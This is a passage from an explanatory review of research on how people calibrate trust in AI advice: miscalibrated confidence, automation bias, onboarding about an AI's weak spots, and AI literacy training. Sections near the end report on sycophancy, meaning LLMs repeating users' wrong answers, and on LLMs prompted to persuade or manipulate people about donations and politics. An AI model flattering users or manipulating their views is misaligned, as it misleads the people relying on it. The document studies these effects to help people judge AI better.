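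It would be surprising if they had noticed, since without the right answers they could only compare the AI's choices with their own. Even with the answers, ten photos are far too few to tell an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. A score of seven out of ten is only 1.3 times as likely from the first as from the second. It takes more than 80 cases to clearly distinguish a ten-point gap from luck.

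In the second experiment, the researchers gave participants much more help. They told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and explained what that meant. After each of the ten practice photos, participants learned whether their final choice was right, and at the end of practice they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. They again got no feedback on the 30 test photos.

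This help made people better at recognising miscalibration. With the overconfident AI, it significantly reduced how often they switched to a wrong answer, but they also switched to right answers less often. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the AI improved their accuracy no more than it had in the first experiment. With the underconfident AI, the help made no significant difference to people's behaviour or accuracy.

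These are the results for the three groups that received the help:

| AI | Switched to its right answers | Switched to its wrong answers | Accuracy gained from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 27% | 29% | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 20% | 32% | 8.0 points |
| Underconfident | 20% | 32% | 7.0 points |

The percentages in the middle columns look low, apparently because they count all the photos the AI got right or wrong, including those where the participant had already chosen the AI's city and had nothing to switch. The 20% therefore doesn't mean people turned down four out of five useful corrections.

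General wariness is a poor response to an AI that is usually right. With the overconfident AI, switches to right answers fell from 27% without the help to 20% with it. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photos, so each person got about one and a half fewer photos correct because of this fall. Since the AI was wrong on only nine photos, people would have had to cut their switches to wrong answers by at least 17 percentage points to make up for it.

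### A warning that people took too broadly

The warning about miscalibration seems to have lowered people's opinion of the AI as a whole. Both groups with a miscalibrated AI rated their trust in its confidence figures lower than the group with a well-calibrated AI did, which was reasonable. They also rated their trust in its predictions lower, even though all three AIs were equally accurate.

For the underconfident AI, this was the wrong lesson, because the researchers had explained that its answers were right more often than its stated confidence implied. In the dots experiment's terms, baseline trust should have gone up, as it did among people who learned about an underconfident AI from 50 rounds of feedback. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI by social rules, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

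The message's wording may have made things worse. To explain overconfidence, it gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points and twice the real one. Participants who took 20 points off the AI's average confidence of 80% would have put its accuracy at 60%. People got about 65% of these photos right on their own, so those participants would have had good reason to prefer their own answers. The correct adjustment of 10 points would have put the AI at 70%, more accurate than people on their own. Participants did see the AI's actual accuracy after practice, which should have corrected the impression, but perhaps they remembered the warning better than the score.

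### Why did practice work with dots but not with photos?

The lack of feedback is enough to explain why people in the first photo experiment didn't notice the miscalibration, but it can't explain why knowing about it didn't help people in the second.

One likely reason is that people had opinions about the photos. In the dots experiment, participants had only the AI's confidence to go on. The photo participants had already chosen a city, so doubting the AI meant keeping their own answer. Yaniv (2012) found something similar without any AI, in three studies in which people used others' opinions to estimate the calories in foods. Participants who could not form their own estimate first were more accurate than those who could, because they weighed the opinions without bias, while the others clung to their own estimates. The more accurate group was also less confident, so they didn't realise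 they had an advantage. A warning about an AI's confidence may give people who already have an answer another reason to keep it.

Another difference is that feedback in the dots experiment never stopped. Participants could try a cut-off, see it fail and adjust it while the researchers were measuring their success. The photo participants had ten rounds of feedback and then had to apply what they had learned without any.

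Longer observation doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched pairs of invented human advisers answer 120 questions. Participants saw each adviser's confidence and then the right answer, and every 30 questions they saw a summary of both advisers' accuracy and average confidence. In the main comparison, the two advisers were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other was overconfident or underconfident. Participants then placed 60 bets on questions where the advisers disagreed, with no feedback until the end.

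The results did not support Stanciu and Fiser's prediction that people would correct each adviser's confidence for the miscalibration they had seen and then follow the adviser more likely to be right. Calibration did have some effect, since more confident advisers swayed people more only when they were also well calibrated. People may have trusted miscalibrated advisers less without adjusting the advisers' stated confidence, much as the photo participants seem to have done with the AI. However, the task was considerably harder than the one with the dots, because the advisers showed their confidence on a slider without numbers and participants had to keep track of two advisers at once.

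The size of the miscalibration also matters. With the dots, an AI at 60% confidence was either almost always right or almost always wrong, so a few trials were enough to show which. Small gaps are much harder to see, even with constant feedback. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people 20 rain forecasts each and revealed after each forecast whether it had rained. Different groups saw different versions of the forecasts, including a calibrated one with an expected calibration error of 0.008 and an uncalibrated one with an error of 0.089. People's reported trust did not appear to differ between versions, even though one paired its probabilities with randomly chosen weather. Trust ratings are a blunt measure, but it is still striking that people didn't notice the differences.

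None of these experiments varied the size of the miscalibration, the feedback and people's own knowledge one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. A useful next step would be to repeat the dots experiment with dots that people can partly count and an AI that is usually right but ten points too confident. It would need hundreds of trials. Researchers could then see whether people learn to take ten points off the AI's confidence or just to prefer their own answers.

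## Does it help to show people where a particular AI fails?

Showing people how a system fails makes them better at catching that kind of failure, but not other kinds. Just warning them that it can fail tends to help much less. Researchers have also taught people the situations in which an AI is often wrong, which raised accuracy on an image task but made no clear difference on a question-answering task.

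Participants in the coloured dots experiment had to discover the AI's weaknesses by trial and error. Someone who already knows a system's weaknesses could instead explain them to users, and researchers in aviation and process control tried this long before chatbots existed.

### Explaining the bias

Automated aids encourage two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured both in students using a simple flight simulator.

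In one experiment, 80 students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check the aid against them.

Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. But on the other 88 events they responded correctly 83 times, compared with 72 for students without it. Overall, students gained about 11 correct responses with the aid and lost about six.

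The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the real figure was 94%, so telling them that the aid makes mistakes would have taught them nothing new. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often did follow fewer of its wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44), but this may only mean that students who checked the gauges noticed more of the aid's errors.

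In another experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. Skitka gave them one of three kinds of training:

| What students heard before they started | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, because people over-rely on such aids and make two specific kinds of mistake | 2.59 |

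Explaining the bias to students reduced commission errors, in which they followed a wrong instruction, by about a third. Ordering them to check made no significant difference on its own, and neither did having a second person watch the screen or putting the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Even the students who knew which mistakes to expect followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

None of the training reduced omission errors, in which people miss an event that the automation doesn't announce. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), also reports that training reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, but not omission errors. One plausible reason is that a wrong instruction appears on the screen, which gives people a moment to remember their training. An unannounced event gives them no such reminder, so they have to keep watching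 the gauges while they steer.

The training was about the students' own tendencies, and nobody told them which events the aid would get wrong. Skitka reports only these two kinds of error for the second experiment, so we can't tell whether the trained students also ignored more of the correct instructions.

### Letting people experience the failures

A trainer can also let people find out for themselves that a system fails. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The aid could fail by not raising the alarm or giving the wrong diagnosis.

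The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid on ten faults. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid handled all ten faults correctly. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the researchers gave them feedback to make sure they noticed.

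The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warned only | Warned, and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when there was no alarm | 14 | 19 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

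The results cover only 23 students, and the 18% is two people, but the difference on the first missed alarm is too large to attribute to chance. Two failures in practice were enough to keep most students watching, whereas most of those who were only warned were unprepared.

The warned group seems to have learned the same lesson from missing one alarm during the test, since far fewer of them missed the next one. Training therefore spared people roughly one mistake on the job. A course is very valuable if that mistake could kill somebody, but hardly worthwhile if it would only waste five minutes.

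Experiencing missed alarms did not improve how the students handled wrong diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The students had seen around 20 correct diagnoses in a row by the final fault, and about three-quarters of them accepted the wrong diagnosis they were given for it.

Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had experienced some wrong diagnoses from the aid during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

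Bahner and colleagues see this partly as good news, because it shows people can distrust one function of a system without distrusting the rest. By contrast, the people who learned that an AI's confidence in its guesses about city photos was miscalibrated also lost trust in the guesses themselves. But if a lesson about one kind of failure doesn't carry over to others, a course has to demonstrate every kind that people need to catch. That is feasible for an aid that only raises alarms and suggests diagnoses, but harder for a chatbot that writes code, summarises contracts and answers medical questions, because it can fail in many more ways.

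Checking more doesn't guarantee people will spot the error. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it did so just after checking every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Those students needed practice at interpreting the readings, and seeing more failures in training might not have helped them.

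The researchers measured what students clicked on but didn't ask them how likely the aid was to be right. So the experiment shows that people can learn to check more, but not that their confidence in the aid became better calibrated.

### Can training remove automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This fits both sets of experiments if it means that no training eliminates the bias. But training can reduce it, since Skitka's students followed a third fewer wrong instructions.

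The review also concludes that people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. People in both the flight simulator and the spacecraft simulation were busy with other tasks, which may be why a plain warning had so little effect.

A warning did better in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on hiring. Participants chose job applicants using a dashboard that showed an AI's recommendations. Those who learned about possible system errors checked the recommendations more than those who received only general information. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. Perhaps the warning worked because people reading applications, unlike pilots in flight, can safely stop to check something.

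People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This correlation doesn't show that the warning led to better choices, because conscientious people may both check more and choose better.

### When the AI makes a good first impression

People who aren't shown an AI's failures will usually see its successes first, because most AI systems in use are right most of the time. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) show in *Automation Bias in Mammography* that this can have bad results. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

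The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when it was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

The radiologists had a decent reason to think the AI was better than it was, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. An AI that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the remaining mammograms, would get all ten right only about 3% of the time.

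However, the study had no training arm. Every radiologist saw the ten right suggestions first, so we can't tell whether those suggestions caused the later mistakes or whether seeing some failures would have prevented them. The spacecraft experiment is better evidence because its two groups had the same preparation except for the two missed alarms. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the studies showing harm from reliance on AI are too few or too limited to establish how large or lasting that harm is.

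Trainers can also show too many failures, as the logic tutorial by He and colleagues may have done. People who see a string of carefully chosen errors may conclude that the AI is useless, so a demonstration should come with a realistic figure for how common the failures are.

### Teaching people the weak spots of an AI

Experiencing missed alarms made people check more whenever there was no alarm. This was sensible, since nothing told them when the aid was about to miss a fault. A more ambitious kind of training tells people which cases an AI tends to get wrong, so that they can trust it on the others. Researchers call this onboarding, and for an AI that looks for traffic lights in photos it could work like this:

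1. Researchers collect photos for which they know the right answer, the AI's answer, and how people answered with the AI's help.
2. They look for groups of similar photos in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A program can do this by turning each photo into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar photos get similar numbers.
3. They pick a typical example from each group, or write a sentence such as "the AI often misses traffic lights in hazy photos".
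4. Trainees judge some photos from each group, find out whether they and the AI were right, and see the lesson.
5. Researchers test the trainees on new photos and compare them with people who used the same AI without onboarding.

The second step can produce false lessons. A program that searches hundreds of small groups of cases will find some where the AI did badly only by chance. So researchers need to confirm each weakness on new cases before teaching it.

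Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) tried teaching people with examples in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. They assumed that people faced with a new case apply the lesson of the most similar example they remember, if it is similar enough. They then worked out which set of examples would help such a person most.

Crowd workers practised on these examples with the AI's help and tried to write their own guidelines for when to rely on it. The task was to answer questions that required combining facts from several passages. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples improved. But those workers may have been more careful than the rest, and careful people would probably have done better anyway, which weakens the evidence that the lessons helped.

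In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues gave people the rules in words. An LLM wrote a description of each group of cases. The researchers' program then looked for cases that the description wrongly included or left out, and the LLM revised it.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks: finding traffic lights in blurry photos and answering multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT's help. All participants saw a card that summarised the AI's performance. On the photos, people who also went through onboarding were about 5% more accurate without taking longer. On the multiple-choice questions, onboarding had no clear benefit. People who got recommendations about when to trust the AI, but no onboarding, did worse than people who got neither.

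The researchers suspected that onboarding added little on the questions because people could already tell from ChatGPT's explanations when to trust it. This is possible, but Steyvers and colleagues found that people could barely tell right LLM answers from wrong ones by reading the explanations. Onboarding may also have added little because a question that ChatGPT gets wrong may look just like one it gets right, whereas people can see when a photo is unusually dark or blurry.

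### What makes an error teachable?

Suppose an AI looks for traffic lights in 1,000 photos, of which 200 are hazy. It is right on 60% of the hazy photos and 90% of the clear ones. A person working alone is right on 80% of each kind. Once they know the AI does worse on hazy photos, they should use their own judgement on those and follow the AI on the clear ones.

How much they gain depends on how well they recognise a hazy photo:

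gain in accuracy = r × h × g − (1 − r) × f × l

Here r is the share of photos that are hazy, and h is the share of those that the person recognises as hazy. The person is g more accurate than the AI on hazy photos. On clear photos, f is the share that the person mistakes for hazy, and l is how much more accurate the AI is than the person. (The formula assumes that the hazy photos people recognise are no harder or easier than the ones they miss.)

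If the person recognises 70% of the hazy photos and mistakes 10% of the clear ones for hazy, the gain is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, or two percentage points. Other people would get different results from the same lesson:

| What the person does | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Follows the AI on every photo | 840 |
| Recognises every hazy photo and mistakes no clear ones | 880 |
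| Recognises 70% of hazy photos and mistakes 10% of clear ones | 860 |
| Recognises 70% of hazy photos and mistakes 35% of clear ones | 840 |
| Becomes warier in general and overrules the AI on a random 30% of photos | 828 |

In the fourth row, the person has learned a true fact about the AI but gains nothing from it. In the last row, the lesson makes them less accurate than they would be without it. A demonstration that only leaves people with a bad opinion of the AI can do the same. To benefit, people must be able to recognise the cases where the AI tends to fail before they know the right answer.

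People also need a better option than following the AI when they reach a case where it tends to fail. Someone who is right on only 55% of hazy photos should still follow an AI that does better than that, even though hazy photos are where it does worst. Onboarding designed around the average person could therefore harm people who are worse than average at the task. This matters less when people can look up the answer. A lawyer who knows that LLMs invent citations can check whether each case exists in a legal database.

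Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions are a nearly ideal case for this kind of teaching, because the AI nearly always got them wrong and anybody can recognise a question about the colour of a uniform. A one-sentence rule to ignore the AI on such questions could have roughly tripled the accuracy of people who had access to it.

But a rule about where an AI fails would help only as long as it stayed true. Newer models often correctly answer questions that earlier ones got wrong, so a model update can make a once-useful lesson harmful.

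Other errors have no pattern that people could be shown. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, nothing in a puzzle indicated whether GPT-4o would get it wrong, so no list of weak spots could have helped participants. They had to check the reasoning. Some ordinary chatbot errors are probably similar, for example when a model does a calculation correctly in one conversation and gets it wrong in the next.

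A weak spot also has to be common enough, or harmful enough, to be worth a lesson. If only 2% of the photos were hazy, recognizing every hazy photo would raise accuracy by just 0.4 points. As models improve, more of their weaknesses are likely to be this rare, and people will find it harder to remember lessons they seldom use. Teaching rare failures still makes sense where a single one could be disastrous, which is why the idea suited cockpits and control rooms.

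## Do general AI literacy courses improve judgement of AI outputs?

General AI literacy courses can change how people use an AI, and a short warning can make people less easily persuaded by one. But there is little evidence that either helps people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Several of the studies couldn't have shown such a benefit, because they had no untrained group for comparison or no cases in which following the AI was clearly right.

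AI literacy courses teach general lessons, such as how LLMs produce text, why they make mistakes, how to write a prompt and how to check the reply. These lessons should stay useful after a model update, unlike lessons about one AI's weak spots, but trainees have to work out for themselves how to apply them to a particular answer.

### Trained doctors still follow wrong advice

The longest course in these studies took 20 hours and taught doctors in Pakistan what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed the course. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors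 in the recommendations for three of the cases.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. The doctors who marked the answers didn't know which group each came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
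| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The harm on the affected cases was probably about twice as large as the table suggests. If the table's averages cover all six cases, and the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those doctors' scores, they lost about 40 points per affected case.

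This is a large effect for people who had spent 20 hours learning about the tool. But it doesn't show that the course failed, because every doctor in the trial had taken it. Suppose the researchers had also tested doctors without the course. The invented results below would all be compatible with the real ones in the first row:

| Group | Score with error-free advice | Score with planted errors | Cost of the errors |
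|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (real results, unadjusted) | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| Untrained, if the course halves the damage | 85% | 61% | 24 points |
| Untrained, if the course does nothing | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| Untrained, if the course makes doctors rely on the AI more | 77% | 71% | 6 points |

In the last row, the course helps doctors when the advice is good and doubles their loss when it is bad. We can't tell from the trial which row is closest to the truth, but it does show that doctors are still vulnerable to bad advice after a fairly serious course.

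Some of the drop may not be automation bias, because a reference book with the same three errors would probably have lowered the scores too. Only a comparison with such a book, or with a mistaken colleague, could show how much of the drop came from the advice being automated. Even so, this is a weak defence of the course. The patient is no better off if the doctor would have believed a book as well, and the course was meant to teach doctors to evaluate this kind of output.

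The planted errors also made ChatGPT wrong in half the cases, presumably far more often than the doctors had reason to expect. The same was true of several of the experiments on untrained people. The same team has since tested nudges as a remedy, on doctors who had already had AI training, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

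Medical students showed a similar weakness in a study with no planted errors. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate.

Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students didn't seem to reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. That may be true, but the ratings are weak evidence for it, because a student who gave up a correct diagnosis after following the AI should rate it as influential. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the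 AI had helped. This study had no untrained group either, so we can't determine the lecture's effect from it.

### Does training explain why some doctors gain more from AI?

The Pakistani team's earlier trial seems much more favourable to training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 doctors, all of whom had also been trained. Those who could use an LLM scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources, and both groups took about the same time per case. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points.

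An LLM is not always this useful to doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, describes a trial published in 2024 in which 50 doctors also diagnosed up to six cases, with or without access to an LLM. Access made almost no difference:

| | 2024 trial | Pakistani trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the LLM | 74% | 43% |
| Doctors with the LLM | 76% | 71% |
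| Lead of the LLM alone over doctors without it | 16 points | about 39 points |
| Share of that lead gained by doctors with the LLM | about an eighth | about 70% |

The difference in the last row may not be due to the 20-hour course. The trials took place in different settings, and the doctors in Pakistan scored much lower without the LLM. People who find a case difficult have more reason to take advice, with or without a course. The 2024 figures are also medians, while those from Pakistan are averages.

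Even if the course did help, it may have done so by making doctors more willing to follow the AI. That would produce a large gain when the AI is good and a large loss when someone plants errors in its advice, and the two Pakistani trials found both. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so in this trial doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers.

However, copying the AI would have led doctors to do worse in some cases. LUMS, the university in Lahore that led the research, reports that doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, says these cases involved red flags and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. The ideal doctor would overrule the AI on those cases and follow it on most of the others, which requires being able to tell them apart. LUMS also says that training in how to evaluate AI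 outputs is essential. That may be right, but this trial can't establish it because both groups had the training.

### What a two-hour workshop changed

A better comparison comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 students there, aged about 13 to 15. All of them solved six science problems with help from a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on AI.

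The workshop explained how LLMs generate text and why a fluent reply can still be wrong. Students then practised on topics unrelated to the later science problems. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good reply, tried it, judged the reply, and revised the prompt if necessary.

For each science problem, the researchers suggested a prompt that students could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out some of the information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the students this.

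| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Students who had attended the workshop clearly behaved differently, but they accepted fewer good prompts as well as fewer poor ones, so it is less clear that they had become better at recognising poor prompts. Clerc and colleagues measured this ability with d′, a discrimination score that is zero for someone who accepts good and poor prompts equally often. It was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act on doubts they already had. The doubling of follow-up questions fits that explanation.

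Clerc and colleagues also asked students to judge whether each reply was correct, which is a different skill from recognising a poor prompt. The workshop group did significantly better, meaning that their judgements differed more between replies to good prompts and replies to poor ones. This is the most encouraging result for AI literacy courses in this group of studies.

This result needs some caution. The researchers didn't collect the students' conversations, to protect their privacy, so they couldn't check the replies that students had judged. Instead, they used the quality of the prompt as a stand-in for the quality of the reply, and confirmed separately that poor prompts tended to get poor replies. A student could do well on this measure by assuming that a poor prompt had probably got a poor reply, without being able to find anything wrong in the reply. That habit is useful, but it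 won't help when a good prompt gets a wrong reply.

The measure also covers only prompts that students accepted. The workshop group rejected more of the poor prompts, so the two groups judged replies to slightly different sets of prompts.

Making students suspicious isn't enough, because they may replace a good prompt with a worse one. Students without the workshop scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it. The workshop group had no such drop, perhaps because they had practised rewriting prompts.

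The modest difference in final scores is harder to attribute to the workshop. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so one group may have been better at science. The analysis also excludes 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. The test took place only two days after the workshop, so the study can't show whether the new habits lasted.

At least one short course has been less successful. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru whose title says that a short-term AI literacy intervention "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". They also describe the research in schools as often exploratory, small or without comparison groups.

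### Feeling more literate

The easiest way to evaluate a course is to ask trainees how much they know about AI or how well they think they can use it. According to *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), researchers typically judge AI literacy tools by such self-reports alone. That paper's own study and the French one both suggest that this is a mistake.

Before the science problems, the French students filled in questionnaires about AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, and about how well they monitor their own thinking. Neither score predicted how they dealt with the prompts or how well they did. The correlation between the AI questionnaire and the final score was 0.01. The workshop group's attitudes to AI hardly changed, although they behaved very differently from the other students. A school that evaluated the workshop by questionnaire might have concluded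 that it achieved almost nothing.

Fan and colleagues found that a course raised self-reported AI literacy and changed behaviour, but the two effects appeared unconnected. The course was LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which players take the part of an LLM in training. Players first predict the next word, then imitate example answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

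The 274 participants then rated their own AI literacy. On a scale from 10 to 70, players averaged 55.2 and viewers 51.4. Players were also harder for an AI to persuade afterwards. But people with higher literacy ratings were no harder to persuade, so players' higher ratings don't explain the game's effect on persuasion.

Objective tests avoid the problem of people misjudging themselves, but trainees can learn a course's content without showing much improvement on broader tests of AI literacy. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed trainees on an AI course that was part of a robotics training programme. Their scores on quizzes about each unit rose significantly, but their scores on two broader tests of AI literacy did not. The numbers were small (the first group had 13 trainees, from the US Navy and local colleges), so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement on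 the broader tests.

None of these questionnaires and tests replaces asking people how likely particular AI answers are to be right and then checking those answers. Someone can know that LLMs predict the next word and sometimes invent facts, and still not know whether a particular answer contains any.

### Can people prompt their way to better advice?

Some courses try to improve the answers themselves by teaching people to prompt well. One aim is to reduce sycophancy, an LLM's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

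Sycophancy makes calibration harder because an AI's agreement becomes weaker evidence that you are right. Suppose you answer 60% of true/false questions correctly, an AI answers 75% correctly, and your mistakes are independent. When the AI reaches the same answer as you on its own, that answer is right about 82% of the time. If the AI only repeats what you told it, your answer is still right 60% of the time. A user who mistakes that repetition for independent agreement will be overconfident by about 22 percentage points.

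Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether training could reduce this. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots did four survival tasks, each of which involved ranking items by importance in an emergency. For each task, participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They received the training between the second and third tasks.

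All participants watched a video on AI literacy that also mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other learned five ways to get independent advice, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking the AI to criticise an idea and asking for evidence.

The AI did tend to repeat people's mistakes. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, and the more of their wrong items the AI repeated, the worse their final rankings were. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that words already in a conversation can become more likely to appear in the reply, even if the model has no tendency to agree with the user. This may partly explain the repetition.

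After the special training, the AI was much less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had, with the odds falling by about three-quarters relative to the other group. But it still included users' wrong items about as often as before. A user who wrongly thinks a mirror is one of the six most important items gains little if the AI ranks it fourth instead of second. Neither course made a significant difference to the final rankings.

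Even the fall in copied positions may be somewhat exaggerated. At the start, the AI's order matched that of the specially trained group's wrong items more closely than it matched the other group's, so some of the fall might have happened without the training.

The study compares two kinds of prompting advice, so it doesn't show what people would have done without any AI literacy training. It also doesn't measure whether people got better at judging the AI's advice. Prompting well and judging well are separate skills, although a person who knows they gave the AI only their own guess has a good reason to discount its agreement.

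### Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them

People can also instruct an AI to mislead others. Fan and colleagues tested this with an AI that asked participants to donate to a children's charity, tried to get money from them without naming a specific cause, or recommended certain hotels. Averaged over the three situations, people who had played the LLM game had 42% lower odds of going along with the AI than the viewers did. If half of the viewers had gone along with it, about 37% of the players would have. The estimate is uncertain, and the true reduction in the odds could be as small as 4%. Participants knew that no real money was involved.

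A much larger study tested an intervention that was only a paragraph of text. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their political attitudes, talked to an LLM, and rated those attitudes again. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 other political questions. The LLM argued against the participant's initial position, or in a random direction if they had started near the middle.

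Some participants first read a warning that LLMs can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take worked no better than the general warning.

The halving may even understate the effect. Since the AI usually argued against people's first answers, some of the movement was probably people with extreme answers drifting back towards the middle, as they often do when they answer a question twice. A warning about AI can't prevent that, so it may have removed more than half of the real persuasion. (The paper has not yet been through peer review.)

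### Why resisting persuasion is not calibration

Political attitudes usually have no correct answer to calibrate them against. Even for factual claims, it is an improvement for people to change their views less after hearing from an AI only if they would otherwise have changed them too much.

Suppose an AI argues for 100 factual claims, and people start out 50% confident in each. After hearing the arguments, people without a warning become 80% confident. A warning halves the change, so people who have read it stop at 65%. Whether they are better calibrated depends on how many of the claims are true:

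| Claims that are true | Without the warning (80% confident) | With the warning (65% confident) | Brier score without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Well calibrated | Underconfident by 15 points | 0.160 → 0.183 |
| 65 | Overconfident by 15 points | Well calibrated | 0.250 → 0.228 |
| 50 | Overconfident by 30 points | Overconfident by 15 points | 0.340 → 0.273 |

The warning lowers people's confidence by the same amount in every row. This makes them worse judges of a reliable AI and better judges of an unreliable one. It never helps them tell true claims from false ones, because their confidence drops equally for both, and AUC stays at 0.5.

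A better warning would make people discount false claims more than true ones. Orchinik and Rand's experiments can't show whether theirs does, because every participant talked to an AI instructed to persuade them, so the warning was always apt. They didn't test it with an AI that was trying to give a balanced and accurate answer, which is presumably what most people want from a chatbot. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general, and note that a warning might work differently on factual beliefs.

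Participants' general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which the researchers see as encouraging. This suggests that people didn't conclude that AI is useless. But a trust rating can stay the same while people discount everything the AI tells them in a particular conversation, including the parts that are true.

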